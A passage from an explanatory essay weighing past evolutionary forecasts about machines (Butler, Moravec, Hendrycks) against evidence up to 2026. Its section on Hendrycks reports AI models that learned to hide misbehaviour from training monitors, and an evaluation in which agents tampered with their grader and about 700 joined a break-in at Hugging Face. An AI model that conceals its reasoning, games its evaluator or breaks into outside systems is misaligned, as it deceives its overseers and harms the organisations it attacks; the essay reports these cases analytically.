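Butler's specific examples fared less well. He suggested that watches might drive clocks to extinction, but many walls still have clocks, and mobile phones have replaced many uses of both. He also said it was simply a question of time before machines made humanity the inferior race. That hasn't happened in 163 years, but he gave no date, so the prediction can't be counted as wrong.

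In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need ten trillion operations per second to match a human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed for roughly $5 million in 2003, and a $500 games console matched it in 2020. Both forecasts came true early, though these comparisons are rough because there are different ways to count operations.

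Moravec got these dates by extending the trend in the price of computing, not by reasoning about selection. The fast computers arrived, but they didn't think like people. He also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within 50 years, a deadline that falls in 2038.

Hans Moravec used evolution to explain which abilities would be hardest to build into machines. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning is recent, so he thought it would be easier to make machines do well on intelligence tests than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This has held up fairly well. AI can write most of a company's code, while household robots are still clumsy. But computers learned to recognise faces and speech before they could write a good essay, so the age of an ability is an imperfect guide to how hard it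 is to build.

### Hendrycks after three years

Hendrycks attached few dates to his expectations in 2023, but events up to late 2026 bear on several of them.

| Expectation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| There will be many varied AIs, not just one | Correct: developers have shared well over a million models on Hugging Face |
| Companies will hand more work to AI and check it less | Partly correct: AI wrote most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, but engineers still reviewed it |
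| Competition will weaken safety measures | Mixed: Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but OpenAI later shelved a model over safety |
| AIs will deceive the people who evaluate them | Correct in some tests |
| Many generations of AI will pass within minutes | Not observed |
| Selfish AIs will outcompete the rest | Not observed |

The most striking evidence is on deception. Lo and Zhao cite research in which trainers penalised AI models when their written reasoning showed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Lo and Zhao also cite the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents took part, and much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents joined the break-in.

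Hendrycks predicted this sort of behaviour, but his success doesn't show that he was right about the cause. The models in the first case learned during training to hide their misbehaviour, rather than outcompeting honest rivals over many generations. Instrumental convergence also gives reason to expect agents to interfere with their graders, so the successful forecast is weaker evidence for his evolutionary explanation.

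Three years is too short to judge Hendrycks's main claim, that people are likely to lose control to selfish AIs. His estimate that the chance of doom was above 80% can't be scored yet either, and even once the outcome is known, it won't show whether the right figure was 80% or 20%.

### Directions, dates and outcomes

Evolutionary reasoning has usually been better at identifying the direction of a pressure than at predicting the timing or exact form of the outcome. Lenski's bacteria kept getting fitter, engines replaced horses, and machines took over more of their own regulation, although Cattell got even the direction wrong. But biologists didn't foresee which flask's bacteria would start eating citrate, and the growing number of horses would have misled an observer for most of a century.

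The direction of a change is also easier to guess than its date. Someone guessing at random will correctly predict whether a quantity rises or falls about half the time, but has almost no chance of naming the right year. And people tend to remember forecasts that came true. Butler's letter is famous partly because machines kept improving, whereas few people now read Victorian predictions that failed. The true success rate is probably lower than these well-known cases suggest.
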